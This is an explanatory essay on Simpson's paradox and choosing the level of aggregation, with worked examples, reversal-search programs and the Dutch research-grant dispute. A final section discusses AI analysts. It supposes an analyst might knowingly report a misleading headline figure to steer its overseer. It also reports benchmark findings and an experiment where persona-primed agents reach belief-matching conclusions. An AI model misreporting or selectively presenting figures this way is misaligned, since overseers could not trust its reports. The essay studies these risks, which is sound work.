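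Liu and Meng (2014), in *A Fruitful Resolution to Simpson's Paradox via Multi-Resolution Inference*, also try to do without causal diagrams. They prefer to speak of resolution, or how closely patients must match before an analyst compares them, because analysts can adjust resolution but can only assume exchangeability. They argue that patients should match on characteristics that the treatment doesn't affect.

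Suppose a new heart drug lowers cholesterol by 20 points and the old drug hardly changes it. A patient on the new drug who measures 240 afterwards started at about 260, so comparing that patient with someone on the old drug who also measures 240 would be misleading. The later measurement is still useful, because an analyst who knows about the 20-point drop can add it back and compare patients who started at the same level. That may be better than splitting patients by the later measurement or ignoring cholesterol.

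Closer matching makes a comparison more relevant to a particular patient but leaves fewer patients to compare, so the best level of detail depends partly on whom the figure is for. The analyst still needs causal knowledge of which characteristics the treatment would change. Liu and Meng accept that data cannot test this.

### Forecasts and descriptions

Christensen separates prediction from causation and thinks getting predictions right matters more. A prediction should use whatever the person knows when choosing. A doctor knows the patient's sex and can use the separate figures for each sex, but a farmer holding a seed doesn't know how tall it will grow and has to use the pooled figures. Knowing the height would change the farmer's choice. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay point out that if only short varieties were available, or only tall ones, the farmer should plant black.

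The pooled table in the medical story can answer a forecasting question, although Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay find it difficult to think of any question it would answer. Suppose a hospital manager wants to know what share of next year's drug takers will recover, and expects doctors to go on prescribing as before. The answer is 50%. If the hospital gave the drug to everyone, 40% would recover. The manager needs a different figure from the one the doctor needs, even if both accept that the drug does harm.

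A pooled figure is only good for forecasting if the sample has the same mix of groups as the population. Christensen notes that researchers could have collected the farming data by sampling tall and short plants separately. Suppose they picked 40 of each from a field where only 5% of plants are tall. Reweighting the rows to match the field gives a high yield for 25% of white plants and 31% of black plants, so the farmer should plant black after all. We can't tell from the counts in the table alone whether the plants were sampled this way.

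Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay discuss an example that doesn't involve choosing a treatment. The statistician David Hand published it in 1994, comparing psychiatric patients in 1970 and 1975. Men's share of the patients rose among those aged 65 or under and those over 65, but fell overall. A manager deciding how many beds to set aside for men needs the overall share, while a researcher studying how the balance of men and women changed among patients of similar age needs the separate shares for each age group. Hand wrote that neither analysis is wrong and that "it depends on what we want to find out".

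The right figures for holding people to account can also depend on whether the complaint is about, say, Berkeley's admissions committees or the university as a whole.

### Reversals without causes

The philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that a reversal can be surprising even when causation has nothing to do with it. Their example involves two bags of marbles. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, give invented counts for it:

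| Red marbles | Bag 1 | Bag 2 | Both bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 180 of 200 (90%) | 100 of 300 (33%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |
| Small | 480 of 600 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 490 of 700 (70%) |

In each of two bags, big marbles are more likely than small ones to be red, but once someone empties both bags into a box, small marbles are more likely to be red. Neither a marble's size nor its bag causes its colour. Anyone who wants a red marble should pick a big one when drawing from a bag and a small one when drawing from the box. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay resolve a similar puzzle about poker chips in hats the same way. They think reversals are surprising because people expect a whole to behave like its parts, as it often does in logic. For example, if rain would cancel a match and snow would too, then "rain or snow" would cancel it.

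The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another non-causal explanation, by the philosopher Branden Fitelson. People may confuse two statements about evidence. The first is that, among marbles in bag 2, being big raises the chance of being red. This is true, since 33% of the big marbles in that bag are red, compared with 10% of the small ones. The second is that being a big marble from bag 2 raises the chance of being red. This is false, since the rate is 33% for those marbles and 64% for all marbles. Statements of the second kind can't reverse, because if the big marbles in each bag were more likely to be red than marbles in general, big marbles as a whole would be too.

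On Pearl's account, the marbles are an arithmetic reversal and not a paradox, because they don't clash with any belief about causes. Dong and colleagues accept them as a valid but weak counterexample to a purely causal account. Big marbles make up 25% of bag 1 and 75% of bag 2. Filling the bags at random would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times. If someone had sorted the marbles by size and colour, the bag would be a collider and the example would have a causal explanation. This is a good reason to think that reversals in real data usually have causes, but a person choosing a marble doesn't need to know why the bags differ.

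Dong and colleagues think there are better counterexamples, in which people do want to know about an effect but confounding isn't what produced the reversal. They use "confounding" broadly, to include mistakes about mediators and colliders. They give three invented cases:

- **Chance:** In one group, 200 selfish individuals have four offspring each on average and 800 altruistic ones have three. In another group, 800 selfish individuals have two each and 200 altruistic ones have one. The selfish do better in both groups but worse overall, with 2.4 offspring against 2.6. Altruists might be concentrated in the more fertile group purely by chance, if both groups began with few members.
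- **A badly chosen variable:** Half of the patients with low total cholesterol have cardiovascular disease, and so do half of those with high total cholesterol. Among patients with low HDL, one component of the total, the rates are 57% and 62%. Among those with high HDL, they are 40% and 44%. Total cholesterol appears harmful in each group but harmless overall. It is the sum of HDL and LDL, which have opposite effects on the disease, so it has no single effect to estimate.
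- **Repeated measurements:** Researchers measure the heights of 20 American children and the mathematical knowledge of 20 Chinese children every year for six years, pairing the children alphabetically. The two measurements are unrelated within any year. Over all six years they are strongly related, because both sets of children are growing up.

These cases differ in how serious a problem they are for Pearl's rule. In the first case, there is no back-door path to block, so the rule allows both the pooled and the separate comparison, although only the separate one gives the right answer in these data. A larger sample would usually remove the disagreement between the two. In the third case, comparing children within each year gives the sensible answer even if, as Dong and colleagues argue, time isn't a cause of anything. The cholesterol case is the most serious, because the analyst has to replace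 the variable with its components before drawing a useful diagram.

The economist Aris Spanos argued in 2021 that many famous reversals come from badly specified statistical models. In an example about income and education described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a straight line fitted to everyone slopes downwards, but separate lines for men and women slope upwards. Spanos considers the single line a bad model because the averages for men and women differ. On his view, its slope is not trustworthy evidence, so the pooled and separate results do not really conflict.

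Checking whether a model fits the data is sensible, but it can't settle every choice of level. According to the encyclopedia, Spanos's argument would seem to rule out effects that differ between groups, even though their average can be a genuine effect for the whole population. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay raise the farming story as a problem for Spanos, because the farmer needs the pooled figure even though tall and short plants have very different yields.

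### Figures for areas

The choice is especially open when the strata are places. A country can be divided into states, counties or neighbourhoods, and there is often no obvious reason to prefer one division.

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist William Robinson used the 1930 United States census to compare birthplace with literacy. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Among individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.53. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate.

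Suppose immigrants make up 20% of one state, where 8% of immigrants and 2% of other residents are illiterate. In another state they make up 2%, and the illiteracy rates are 10% and 8%. Immigrants have the higher rate in both states, but the state with more immigrants has the lower overall rate, 3.2% compared with 8.0%. An official deciding which state needs more money for reading lessons would want the state rates. Someone deciding whether to offer the lessons specifically to immigrants would need figures on individuals, because the correlation across states would wrongly suggest that immigrants are less likely to be illiterate.

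Even if everyone agrees to use areas, the boundaries can change the result. In *A Million or So Correlation Coefficients* (1979), Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor reported a correlation of about 0.35 between the share of residents over 60 and the Republican share of the vote in Iowa's 99 counties. When they combined the counties into larger districts in different ways, the correlation ranged from strongly negative to almost perfectly positive. The result can depend on the number of districts and, for a given number, on where the boundaries run. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem.

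Four invented counties of equal size are enough to show how this works. In county A, 10% of residents are over 60 and 50% of voters choose the Republican. The figures are 20% and 40% in county B, 20% and 60% in C, and 30% and 50% in D. Across the four counties the correlation is zero. There are three ways to pair them into two districts:

| Districts | Younger district | Older district |
|---|---|---|
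| A with B, C with D | 15% over 60, 45% Republican | 25% over 60, 55% Republican |
| A with C, B with D | 15% over 60, 55% Republican | 25% over 60, 45% Republican |
| A with D, B with C | No difference: both 20% over 60, 50% Republican | No difference |

The older district is 10 points more Republican on one map and 10 points less Republican on another, though nobody has moved or changed their vote. Each map gives correct figures for its own districts, but none shows whether older people are more likely to vote Republican.

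Reversals across spatial scales are also difficult for causal rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Sachdeva and Fotheringham (2023) on relationships that reverse as the scale changes. The encyclopedia notes that scale may stand in for variables that are causes, though it isn't one itself. For example, neighbourhoods might differ in their schools, and regions in their industries. An analyst who could measure those variables could put them in a causal diagram. Without them, the analyst has to choose a scale on other grounds, such as which body will act on the figures and what area it covers.

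### What stating the purpose settles

A presenter who states a specific purpose has fewer figures to choose from. To say which variety a farmer should plant, the presenter needs the total, assuming the sample matches the field. To say which variety does better among plants that grow tall, the presenter needs the table's row for tall plants. But if the question is only how the varieties compare, either will do. A merchant selling white seed could cite the total, a rival selling black seed could cite the rows, and both would be giving correct figures.

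The right choice of areas also depends on the purpose. A campaign manager planning for the next election needs figures for the districts that will be in force. A report on "age and voting in Iowa" could use any district map, counties or a survey of individuals, and its readers might not realise that the choice affected the answer.

Two people who both want to know whether a drug works may still disagree about causes and draw different causal diagrams. A presenter who has already seen all the figures can also choose a purpose that suits the figure they prefer. A stated purpose therefore limits the presenter's choice of figures more when someone else sets it, or when the presenter commits to it before seeing the results.

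The purpose has to be specific enough to identify an estimand, the exact quantity the analysis is meant to find. "How well the drug works" is too vague, because it could mean the recovery rate if doctors keep prescribing as they do now or the rate if every patient took the drug.

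## How often reversals occur and how easily an analyst can find one

A full reversal between pooled and separate figures is unlikely in any one comparison that an analyst picks without looking at the data. But a dataset with many attributes allows an enormous number of comparisons, and an analyst who searches through them will usually find reversals.

### Reversals in random tables

In 2009 Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman estimated how often a table of random counts would show a reversal. The smallest table that can show one has two sides, two outcomes and two strata, so it has eight cells. Their simplest assumption was that every way of dividing the cases among the eight cells is equally likely. They also tried the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that gives more weight to tables with some nearly empty cells. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability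 of a reversal was at most about 3% under either assumption.

Under the first assumption, the exact probability for a large table is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. The four success rates are then independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Let *w* be the share of one side's cases that fall in stratum 1, and let *v* be the other side's share, with *v* the larger. The probability of a reversal is

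(*v* − *w*)² / (12 × *v* × (1 − *w*)).

If each side's rate in each of two strata is drawn independently and uniformly at random, the chance of a reversal depends on how each side's cases are split between the strata. The chance is zero when both sides have the same mix and 3.9% with the mixes in the kidney-stone study. It can't exceed 1 in 12, even when each side's cases are all in a different stratum. The average over all possible mixes is 1 in 60.

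Real tables can be much more prone to reversals than this. In a random table, the two sides' success rates within a stratum differ by 33 points on average. The two kidney operations differed by only four to six points, while small and large stones differed by about 20. Suppose one side leads by the same margin in both strata but has fewer of the easy cases. Its lead turns into a deficit in the total whenever the margin is smaller than

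(difference between the mixes) × (difference between the strata).

If the mixes differ by 20 percentage points and the strata by 30, any lead of less than six points reverses.

### More splits and different group sizes

Pavlides and Perlman's estimate covers a single split into two strata. An analyst with ten yes-or-no attributes can divide the data in 1,023 ways (2¹⁰ − 1), using one attribute or any combination of them. If each attribute alone had an independent 1-in-60 chance of producing a reversal, the chance that at least one did would be about 15%. Combining attributes gives the analyst more chances, but each combination is less likely to produce a full reversal, because the same side must lead in every stratum and dividing by all ten attributes creates up to 1,024 strata.

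Numerical attributes add many more ways to split the data. An analyst can split patients aged 20 to 80 into younger and older groups at 60 different ages. The analyst may also be able to choose the outcome, the period and which two sides to compare.

Changing which cases are in the data can also create a reversal. Yashaswini Mittal proved in 1991 that changing the group sizes is enough to produce one whenever the two sides' ranges of stratum rates overlap. Analysts often influence those sizes when they decide which years, hospitals or kinds of patient to include. The kidney-stone study included 270 patients with small stones who had keyhole surgery. If it had contained only 80 of them, with the same success rate, open surgery would have had the higher overall success rate, 78.0% to 77.7%, and there would have been no reversal.

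### Programs that search for reversals

Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, wrote a program that looks for reversals in trends. They tried it on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where the person asking can accept one answer as the best. They had 11 variables describing each answer and its writer, and wanted to know how each was related to the chance of acceptance. The program works as follows:

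1. Choose a variable, such as an answer's position in a session, meaning a run of answers that one user writes without a long break. Fit a trend to all the answers together.
2. Score the trend +1 if it rises, −1 if it falls and 0 if it isn't statistically significant.
3. Divide the answers by a second variable, such as the length of the session, and score the trend in each stratum the same way.
4. Average the scores of the strata. If the average has a different sign from the pooled score, flag the pair of variables.

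The program flagged seven of the 110 possible pairs. In one of them, answers written later in a session were more likely to be accepted overall, but less likely among sessions of the same length. Users who write many answers in a session tend to write better ones. A session with only one answer counts toward the average for first answers but not for second answers, so the averages for later answers include fewer of the weaker users.

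The program's rule is looser than the usual definition of a reversal. For example, it flagged the time since a user's previous answer when the data were split by position in the session. Acceptance falls as that time increases, both overall and among first answers, which make up about 65% of the data. It rises only among later answers, but these make up most of the strata, and the average counts each stratum equally. The rule can also flag a pair because splitting the data has left too few answers in each stratum for any trend to be significant. Seven in 110 is therefore probably too high an estimate for full reversals.

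*In Search Of* (Downey, 2021) found far fewer reversals in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Of about 84,000 combinations of two opinion questions and a way of grouping people, only 19 showed a reversal, or about one in 4,400, and many of those looked like noise. One that made sense concerned a proposed law against racial discrimination in house sales. Support rose with income within each racial group but fell with income overall, because white respondents were less likely to support the law and more likely to have high incomes.

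Before this search, Downey had chosen a few thousand combinations by hand and found about ten clear reversals, a much higher rate than the search produced. Many of those reversals involved changes over time in people grouped by education or decade of birth. Education levels rise and older generations die, so the relative sizes of these groups are bound to change. An analyst who knows which variables are linked can look where reversals are most likely instead of trying every combination.

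The largest search looked inside subgroups as well as at whole datasets. Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, first list the populations that the attributes can describe, such as "women with degrees in any occupation", and calculate the outcome rate in each. Within each population they take two groups that differ in one attribute, divide both by a second attribute, and check whether the comparison reverses. They ran the program on four public datasets:

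| Dataset | Records | Attributes | Reversals | Reversals after merging duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in the US census | 48,842 | 8 | 3,880 | 3,460 |
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 8,124 | 22 | 6,878 | 4,931 |
| Loan applications | about 3 million | 12 | 18,330 | 16,293 |
| Diabetes | 253,681 | 35 | 1,464,250 | 1,065,189 |

The diabetes data contain almost six reversals per person. This count alone doesn't show that a typical comparison reverses, because the number of comparisons is also huge. If all 35 attributes were yes-or-no, they would describe about 50 quadrillion (3³⁵) populations, almost all of them empty. The program avoids checking the same set of records repeatedly under different descriptions, which makes it nearly seven times as fast as a brute-force search. It has handled artificial datasets with up to 30 million records.

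Duplicate reversals arise when two descriptions pick out the same records or two attributes divide them identically. If a dataset lists both the name and the code of each region, for example, any reversal by name is also a reversal by code. Between 20% and 48% of the reversals in the four datasets belonged to a set of duplicates. Keeping one reversal from each set removes a smaller share, about 27% in the diabetes data. A presenter who says that a result holds both by region and by regional code has only one piece of evidence.

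The version published the following year, Yang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox in Multidimensional Data*, opens with an example from the loan data:

| Region | Moving loans approved | House loans approved |
|---|---|---|
| Leinster | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Ulster | 25.00% | 50.00% |
| Northern Ireland | 14.29% | 22.67% |
| Connacht | 0.00% | 5.26% |
| Munster | 0.00% | 20.00% |
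| All regions | 22.22% | 20.00% |

Lenders approved a larger share of moving loans than of house loans overall, but not in any single region. The two rates tie in Leinster, so this isn't a strict reversal. Yang and colleagues count cases with ties, which raises their totals.

The example may also depend on very few applications. The smallest number of moving loans that fits these percentages is 18, with four approved. Connacht and Munster would then have had three moving loans between them, and one approval in either region would have removed the reversal. The real numbers could be larger, but two approval rates of exactly zero suggest small groups.

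### Reversals that arise by chance

Twelve patients are enough for a full reversal:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 1 of 1 (100%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| All cases | 2 of 6 (33%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Suppose the two treatments are equally good, and each cures 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones. With these group sizes, about 21% of samples would still show A ahead in both rows and behind in the total. A's leads in the rows would be due to chance, but it would trail in the total because B had more of the mild cases.

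This problem remains even with more patients. With 100 times as many, B would almost always lead in the total, but chance would still put one treatment or the other ahead among the mild cases, and again among the severe cases. A would lead in both about a quarter of the time, usually by only a few points. Even in a large dataset, an analyst who finds a reversal therefore needs to check whether the leads within the strata could be due to chance.

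Downey estimates that if two variables are unrelated, the trends in three groups will all go against the overall trend one time in eight. This estimate is too high for most data because it treats the overall trend as independent of the group trends. When the groups are mixed in similar proportions across values of the explanatory variable, the overall trend is close to an average of the group trends, so it is very unlikely to have the opposite sign to all of them.

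Yang and colleagues test whether a reversal is fragile by altering the data. They pick 5% of the records in the comparison at random, switch their outcomes, and check whether the reversal remains. They repeat this 10,000 times and call the reversal robust if it survives at least 95% of the trials. In a second version, they move 5% of the records to different strata while keeping the success rates within the strata roughly the same. The share of reversals that survived the first test rose when they excluded the smallest populations.

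The kidney-stone reversal would probably fail the first test, which requires it to persist in 95% of trials. By a rough calculation, switching 5% of the outcomes would erase or reverse open surgery's lead among large stones in about 8% of trials, so the full reversal could persist in at most about 92%.

A reversal that passes the test may still be due to chance. The test usually adds less random variation than drawing a new sample of patients would, and it doesn't adjust for the number of comparisons the program tried. With a million comparisons, some chance reversals will be large enough to pass. A stricter check is to search half of the records and see whether the reversals also appear in the other half. An analyst can also test the gap in each stratum for statistical significance, using a threshold adjusted for the number of comparisons.

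An analyst can shuffle the data to test whether a pooled trend comes from differences between groups. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, describes a study in which online shoppers spent a larger share of their budget on a purchase the longer they had waited since the last one, as if they had been saving up. Shuffling the prices should have removed this trend, but it remained because frequent buyers tend to buy cheaper things. Among people who had made exactly five purchases, the trend was present in the real data and disappeared after shuffling. The separate figures therefore supported the saving explanation, although the pooled trend was poor evidence for it.

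### The dispute over Dutch research grants

A search program can find a reversal, but people may still disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers disagreed in this way in 2015 over grants from the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO). Van der Lee and Ellemers (2015), in *Gender contributes to personal research funding success in The Netherlands*, examined 2,823 applications for the NWO's Veni grants, which go to early-career researchers. The success rate was 17.7% for men and 14.9% for women, and they concluded that this was evidence of gender bias. Albers (2015), in *Dutch research funding, gender bias, and Simpson's paradox*, gives the women's rate as 14.4%. Physics Today's *Controversial Dutch study shows women continue to face gender bias in academia* (2015) gives it as 14.9%, and only that figure fits the reported P value of 0.045. If men and women had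 equal chances of success, a gap at least this large would arise about 4.5% of the time.

Albers objected that Simpson's paradox made the analysis inappropriate. As at Berkeley, women might have applied more often where success rates were low. In their *Reply to Albers* (2015), van der Lee and Ellemers agreed that the overall gap was no longer significant once they adjusted for discipline. But the gap varied between the nine disciplines more than chance would easily explain (P = 0.025). Women did worse than men mainly in disciplines with many women applicants and low success rates, and van der Lee and Ellemers argued that the paradox couldn't explain gaps within a discipline.

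That is true only if the disciplines don't combine subjects with different success rates. The sociologists Beate Volker and Wouter Steenbeek had made a separate criticism of Van der Lee and Ellemers's work, comparing subjects within the social sciences and using data from more years and other grants. Van der Lee and Ellemers answered in their *Reply to Volker and Steenbeek* (2015) that their data didn't record those subjects.

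Van der Lee and Ellemers also reported that fewer women than men advanced at each stage of the review process, but that comparison has the same weakness if it pools the disciplines. Their evidence from the ratings is harder to dismiss. Women received lower ratings for their quality as researchers, but not for the quality of their proposals. Differences between disciplines could explain this only if they affected one rating and not the other. The ratings could still reflect differences in the applicants' records, so they don't prove bias either.

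The adjusted result shows that the overall gap was weak evidence of bias by reviewers, but men and women may still have had unequal chances, since a real gap can fail to reach significance. Leiden Madtrics' *The causal intricacies of studying gender bias in science* uses "bias" only for a direct effect of gender. By that definition, the 2.8-point gap was a disparity whatever its cause.

The pooled figure had consequences before anyone settled the argument. Albers, van der Molen and Bol (2024) recount in *Gender differences in Dutch research funding over time* that a leading newspaper ran the headline "NWO discriminates against female scientists" and the Dutch parliament discussed the findings. NWO introduced training on implicit bias for its panels and changed the wording of its calls and instructions.

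Albers and colleagues then analysed the grants from 2012 to 2021, adjusting for field in every model to avoid the paradox. Over the whole period, women won 15.1% of the Veni grants they applied for and men won 14.2%. In the adjusted results, women's chances rose and men's fell, but the models assume a steady change from year to year, so they can't show whether the new measures caused it. In the social sciences and humanities, the preferred model puts the 2012 success rates at about 10% for women and 15% for men. For 2021, its coefficients imply about 14% for women and 10% for men. The ten-year total hides both gaps, and a presenter could report either one by choosing only the early or the late years.

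## What AI analysts do when they choose the level themselves

People increasingly give a language model a dataset and a question, and the model writes and runs its own code and produces a report. A model used this way is an AI analyst. It chooses which figures to calculate and which to report. The overseer, whoever acts on the report, may see only the figures the analyst chose to report.

Suppose a company asks an AI analyst whether a new version of a system has fewer incidents than the old one. The figures in this example are invented:

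| Incidents | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 6 of 300 (2.0%) | 27 of 900 (3.0%) |
| Hard tasks | 84 of 700 (12.0%) | 14 of 100 (14.0%) |
| All tasks | 90 of 1,000 (9.0%) | 41 of 1,000 (4.1%) |

The analyst could write either of these headlines, and both would be true:

- "Incidents down from 90 to 41 per 1,000 tasks with new version"
- "New version has higher incident rates on both routine and hard tasks"

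Suppose staff assigned the tasks and were reluctant to give hard ones to an untested version. Then difficulty is a confounder, and the headline about the total is misleading. The new version would have had 107 incidents per 1,000 with the old version's mix of tasks, more than the old version's 90. A manager who saw only the total might switch all the work to the new version and get more incidents.

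Now suppose the new version itself passes hard tasks to a person. The mix of tasks is then part of what the new version changes, as pregnancy was part of what the pill changed. The headline about the separate rates is now the misleading one, because it leaves out the incidents that the new version avoids this way.

The total is incomplete in this case too, since someone still has to do the tasks the new version hands off. If 300 routine and 700 hard tasks arrive and the new version hands 600 of the hard ones to people, it would have about 23 incidents in the 400 it keeps. The old version would have had 90 in all 1,000. The company would have fewer incidents overall only if people had incidents in fewer than about 11% of the tasks they took over.

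The counts are the same in both stories, so the analyst has to find out who chose the tasks. A careful report would also mention that the gaps within the two rows are small enough to be due to chance, while the gap in the total is not.

An AI analyst might choose the wrong headline figure by mistake, for example because it never separated the tasks by difficulty. It might calculate both figures and lean towards the one that fits a belief it got from its instructions. Or it might recognise that a figure is misleading and report it anyway to influence the overseer's decision. A wrong answer is enough to show a mistake, but showing deliberate steering would require evidence of why the analyst chose the figure.

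### A partial reversal in data on coding agents

Researchers have run into a similar problem when comparing real AI systems. AI coding agents propose changes to a program in pull requests, which the program's maintainers can accept ("merge") or reject. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Some carried a label crediting a co-author, usually a person. Maintainers merged 53.8% of these and 79.8% of the rest, as if human help made the work worse. The figures for each agent look very different:

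| Agent | Pull requests | Share with a co-author | Merged, with co-author | Merged, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |

Maintainers merged co-authored pull requests more often than others for four of the five agents, although only the gaps for Copilot and Devin are clearly larger than chance would produce. For Codex, as in the total, they merged co-authored pull requests less often, so the reversal is only partial. Codex supplied about 94% of the pull requests without a co-author and 2% of those with one, so the total mostly compares Codex with the other four agents. If both groups had the same mix of agents as the full dataset, maintainers would have merged about 70% of the co-authored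 pull requests and 61% of the others.

Further adjustments removed most of this advantage. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same software project, Devin's gap fell from 33.5 points to 1.6. Copilot's gap was still 36 points. However, more than half of Copilot's pull requests without a co-author were drafts marked as work in progress, and most contained a single commit (one saved set of changes). Among pull requests with several commits, Copilot's gap was about five points, but this comparison included just 38 pull requests without a co-author and could easily have missed an effect of 20 points.

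It is also unclear whether to adjust for the number of commits. If people help turn a rough draft into finished work, they will often need extra commits to do it. The number of commits is then partly a mediator, and comparing only pull requests with several commits leaves out some of the benefit of human help. If people instead choose to help with work that is already promising, the commits may be a sign of quality that was there before they joined. The records do not show which happened more often.

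A different measure of human involvement reverses the pooled result. Git, the software that tracks these changes, records who wrote a commit and who applied it. Maintainers merged 82.0% of pull requests in which people did both and 47.6% of those in which bots did both. An analyst who is asked whether human involvement helps could therefore report a 26-point disadvantage or a 34-point advantage, depending on the measure, without splitting the dataset.

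Choosing which pull requests to include can change the ranking of the agents. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, started from the same 33,596 pull requests but kept only 7,156, requiring each to be closed, to come from a project with a permissive licence, and to have a review or comment from someone other than its creator. Copilot's merge rate is higher than Devin's in this smaller set (68.0% against 61.6%) but lower in the full set (about 43% against 54%, calculated from Yu and colleagues' figures). One reason for such differences is that Yu and colleagues counted pull requests that were still open as not merged.

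Pinna and colleagues also split the results by type of task. Maintainers merged 82% of documentation changes but only 66% of new features, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will have a better overall rate. Codex had the highest overall rate and led on bug fixes. Claude Code led on documentation and new features, and Cursor led on tests, though both agents' leads rest partly on small samples. Devin beat Codex on tests, 64.7% to 59.6%, but trailed it by 16 points overall. Only six of the 64 comparisons between agents on particular tasks were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Devin's lead over Codex on tests was not one of them. Someone promoting any of several agents could still find a correct figure that favoured it.

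### Mistakes about Simpson's paradox

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on CausalPitfalls, a set of questions about common errors in causal reasoning. For the questions on Simpson's paradox, the models received simulated data in which, for example, a drug looks helpful overall but harms both younger and older patients. The easiest version of the question names age as a confounder and tells the model to adjust for it. The hardest asks only whether the drug affects recovery.

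The models earned 30.6% of the available marks on average when they answered from the raw data, and 40.8% when they could write code to analyse it. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 46.9% from the raw data and 76.0% with code. Code helped the stronger models a lot, probably because they could reason from a few calculated rates instead of hundreds of rows. Some of the weakest models scored lower with code, and often wrote programs that failed. Mistral-7b, for example, dropped from 27.4% to 9.1%.

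Newer models have replaced all ten, so these scores are a poor guide to what current AI analysts can do. But they show that an analyst can miss a reversal without having a motive to.

The marking scheme also covers only part of the problem, because it assumes that the dividing variable is a confounder. It gives full marks only to answers that reject the total, and none to answers that rely on it alone. A model that splits every dataset could therefore score well and still give bad advice about the contraceptive pill.

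CausalPitfalls has a separate set of items in which the variable is a collider, such as admission to hospital, which either of two unrelated diseases can cause. On these items, the models averaged only 10.8% without code and 17.3% with it, while o4-mini scored 36% and 48%. The models may have been worse at recognizing when splitting the data causes the problem, but full marks here also required a suitable method of correction and a statement of assumptions, so the scores on the two sets of items are not strictly comparable.

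*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), a later paper, includes a test item with the same kind of answer key. One university department admits a smaller share of applicants than another overall, but a larger share of both science and humanities applicants. To answer correctly, the model must not call the department less fair on the basis of the total. Some of the test's protocols add social pressure or prompt the model to doubt itself, which is closer to working for an overseer who wants a particular answer. The item still rewards a preference for separate figures, and does not test whether a model can recognise when the total is the right figure.

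Du and colleagues also found that names could influence a model's conclusion more than data. They simulated one dataset in which a drink improved health and another in which it harmed health, and tested each with the drink named "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash always judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the name but called the drink beneficial every time. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, the same result it would have got without looking at the data. An AI analyst with the same weakness might judge a new version of a system more favourably if it were called a "safety update".

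The models' mistakes on the Dutch grant data are harder to judge. Du and colleagues asked whether the success rates showed bias in favour of men. Every model either answered yes or suggested Simpson's paradox, and Du and colleagues marked both answers wrong. In their analysis, women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines, and the gaps within disciplines were consistent with chance.

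But raising the paradox agrees with Albers's position in the published dispute over these grants. It would be fairer to criticise the models for being too confident or for not running the checks.

In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) predicted that language models would generally have difficulty with aggregation levels. They argued that the models do not monitor where their information comes from, and so may apply a pattern from a broad category to a narrower one. In their hypothetical example, industrial regions with high carbon emissions make larger cuts within both Europe and the United States, but smaller cuts when all Western regions are combined. A model asked about Europe might then give the combined answer. They describe this part of their theory as exploratory and largely untested. Some more recent AI analysts have described the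 problem in their own notes, so they can at least recognise it.

### Opposite beliefs and the same data

Those notes come from an experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They wanted to know whether AI analysts with opposite beliefs would reach opposite conclusions from the same data. They chose four questions on which human researchers have disagreed:

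- whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state
- whether coffee affects health
- whether social media affects teenagers' mental health
- whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

For each question they wrote two short descriptions of a scientist, or personas, with opposite beliefs. In the immigration study, one scientist wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration weakens support for welfare. The other wanted looser laws and thought that it does not, and might even increase support. Both had instructions to analyse the data rigorously, and neither had instructions to search for a particular result. Twenty separate agents worked under each persona, which gave 160 reports in all. The main experiment used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and went as follows:

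1. The agent received the data, the question and its persona, and fitted ten statistical models.
2. It reviewed the results, explained what it would change, and fitted ten more.
3. It continued in this way for ten rounds, with all its earlier results available.
4. It chose one of the 100 models as its main finding.

The immigration data came from surveys of about 152,000 people in 46 countries between 1985 and 2016. The agents estimated how support for government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, the two personas' estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. Among 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same surveys, the estimates of those with pro- and anti-immigration views differed by 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap.

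The personas also reported different results on the other three questions. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and when they told every agent in advance exactly which quantity to estimate. The second check rules out the simplest explanation, that the two sides were answering different versions of the question.

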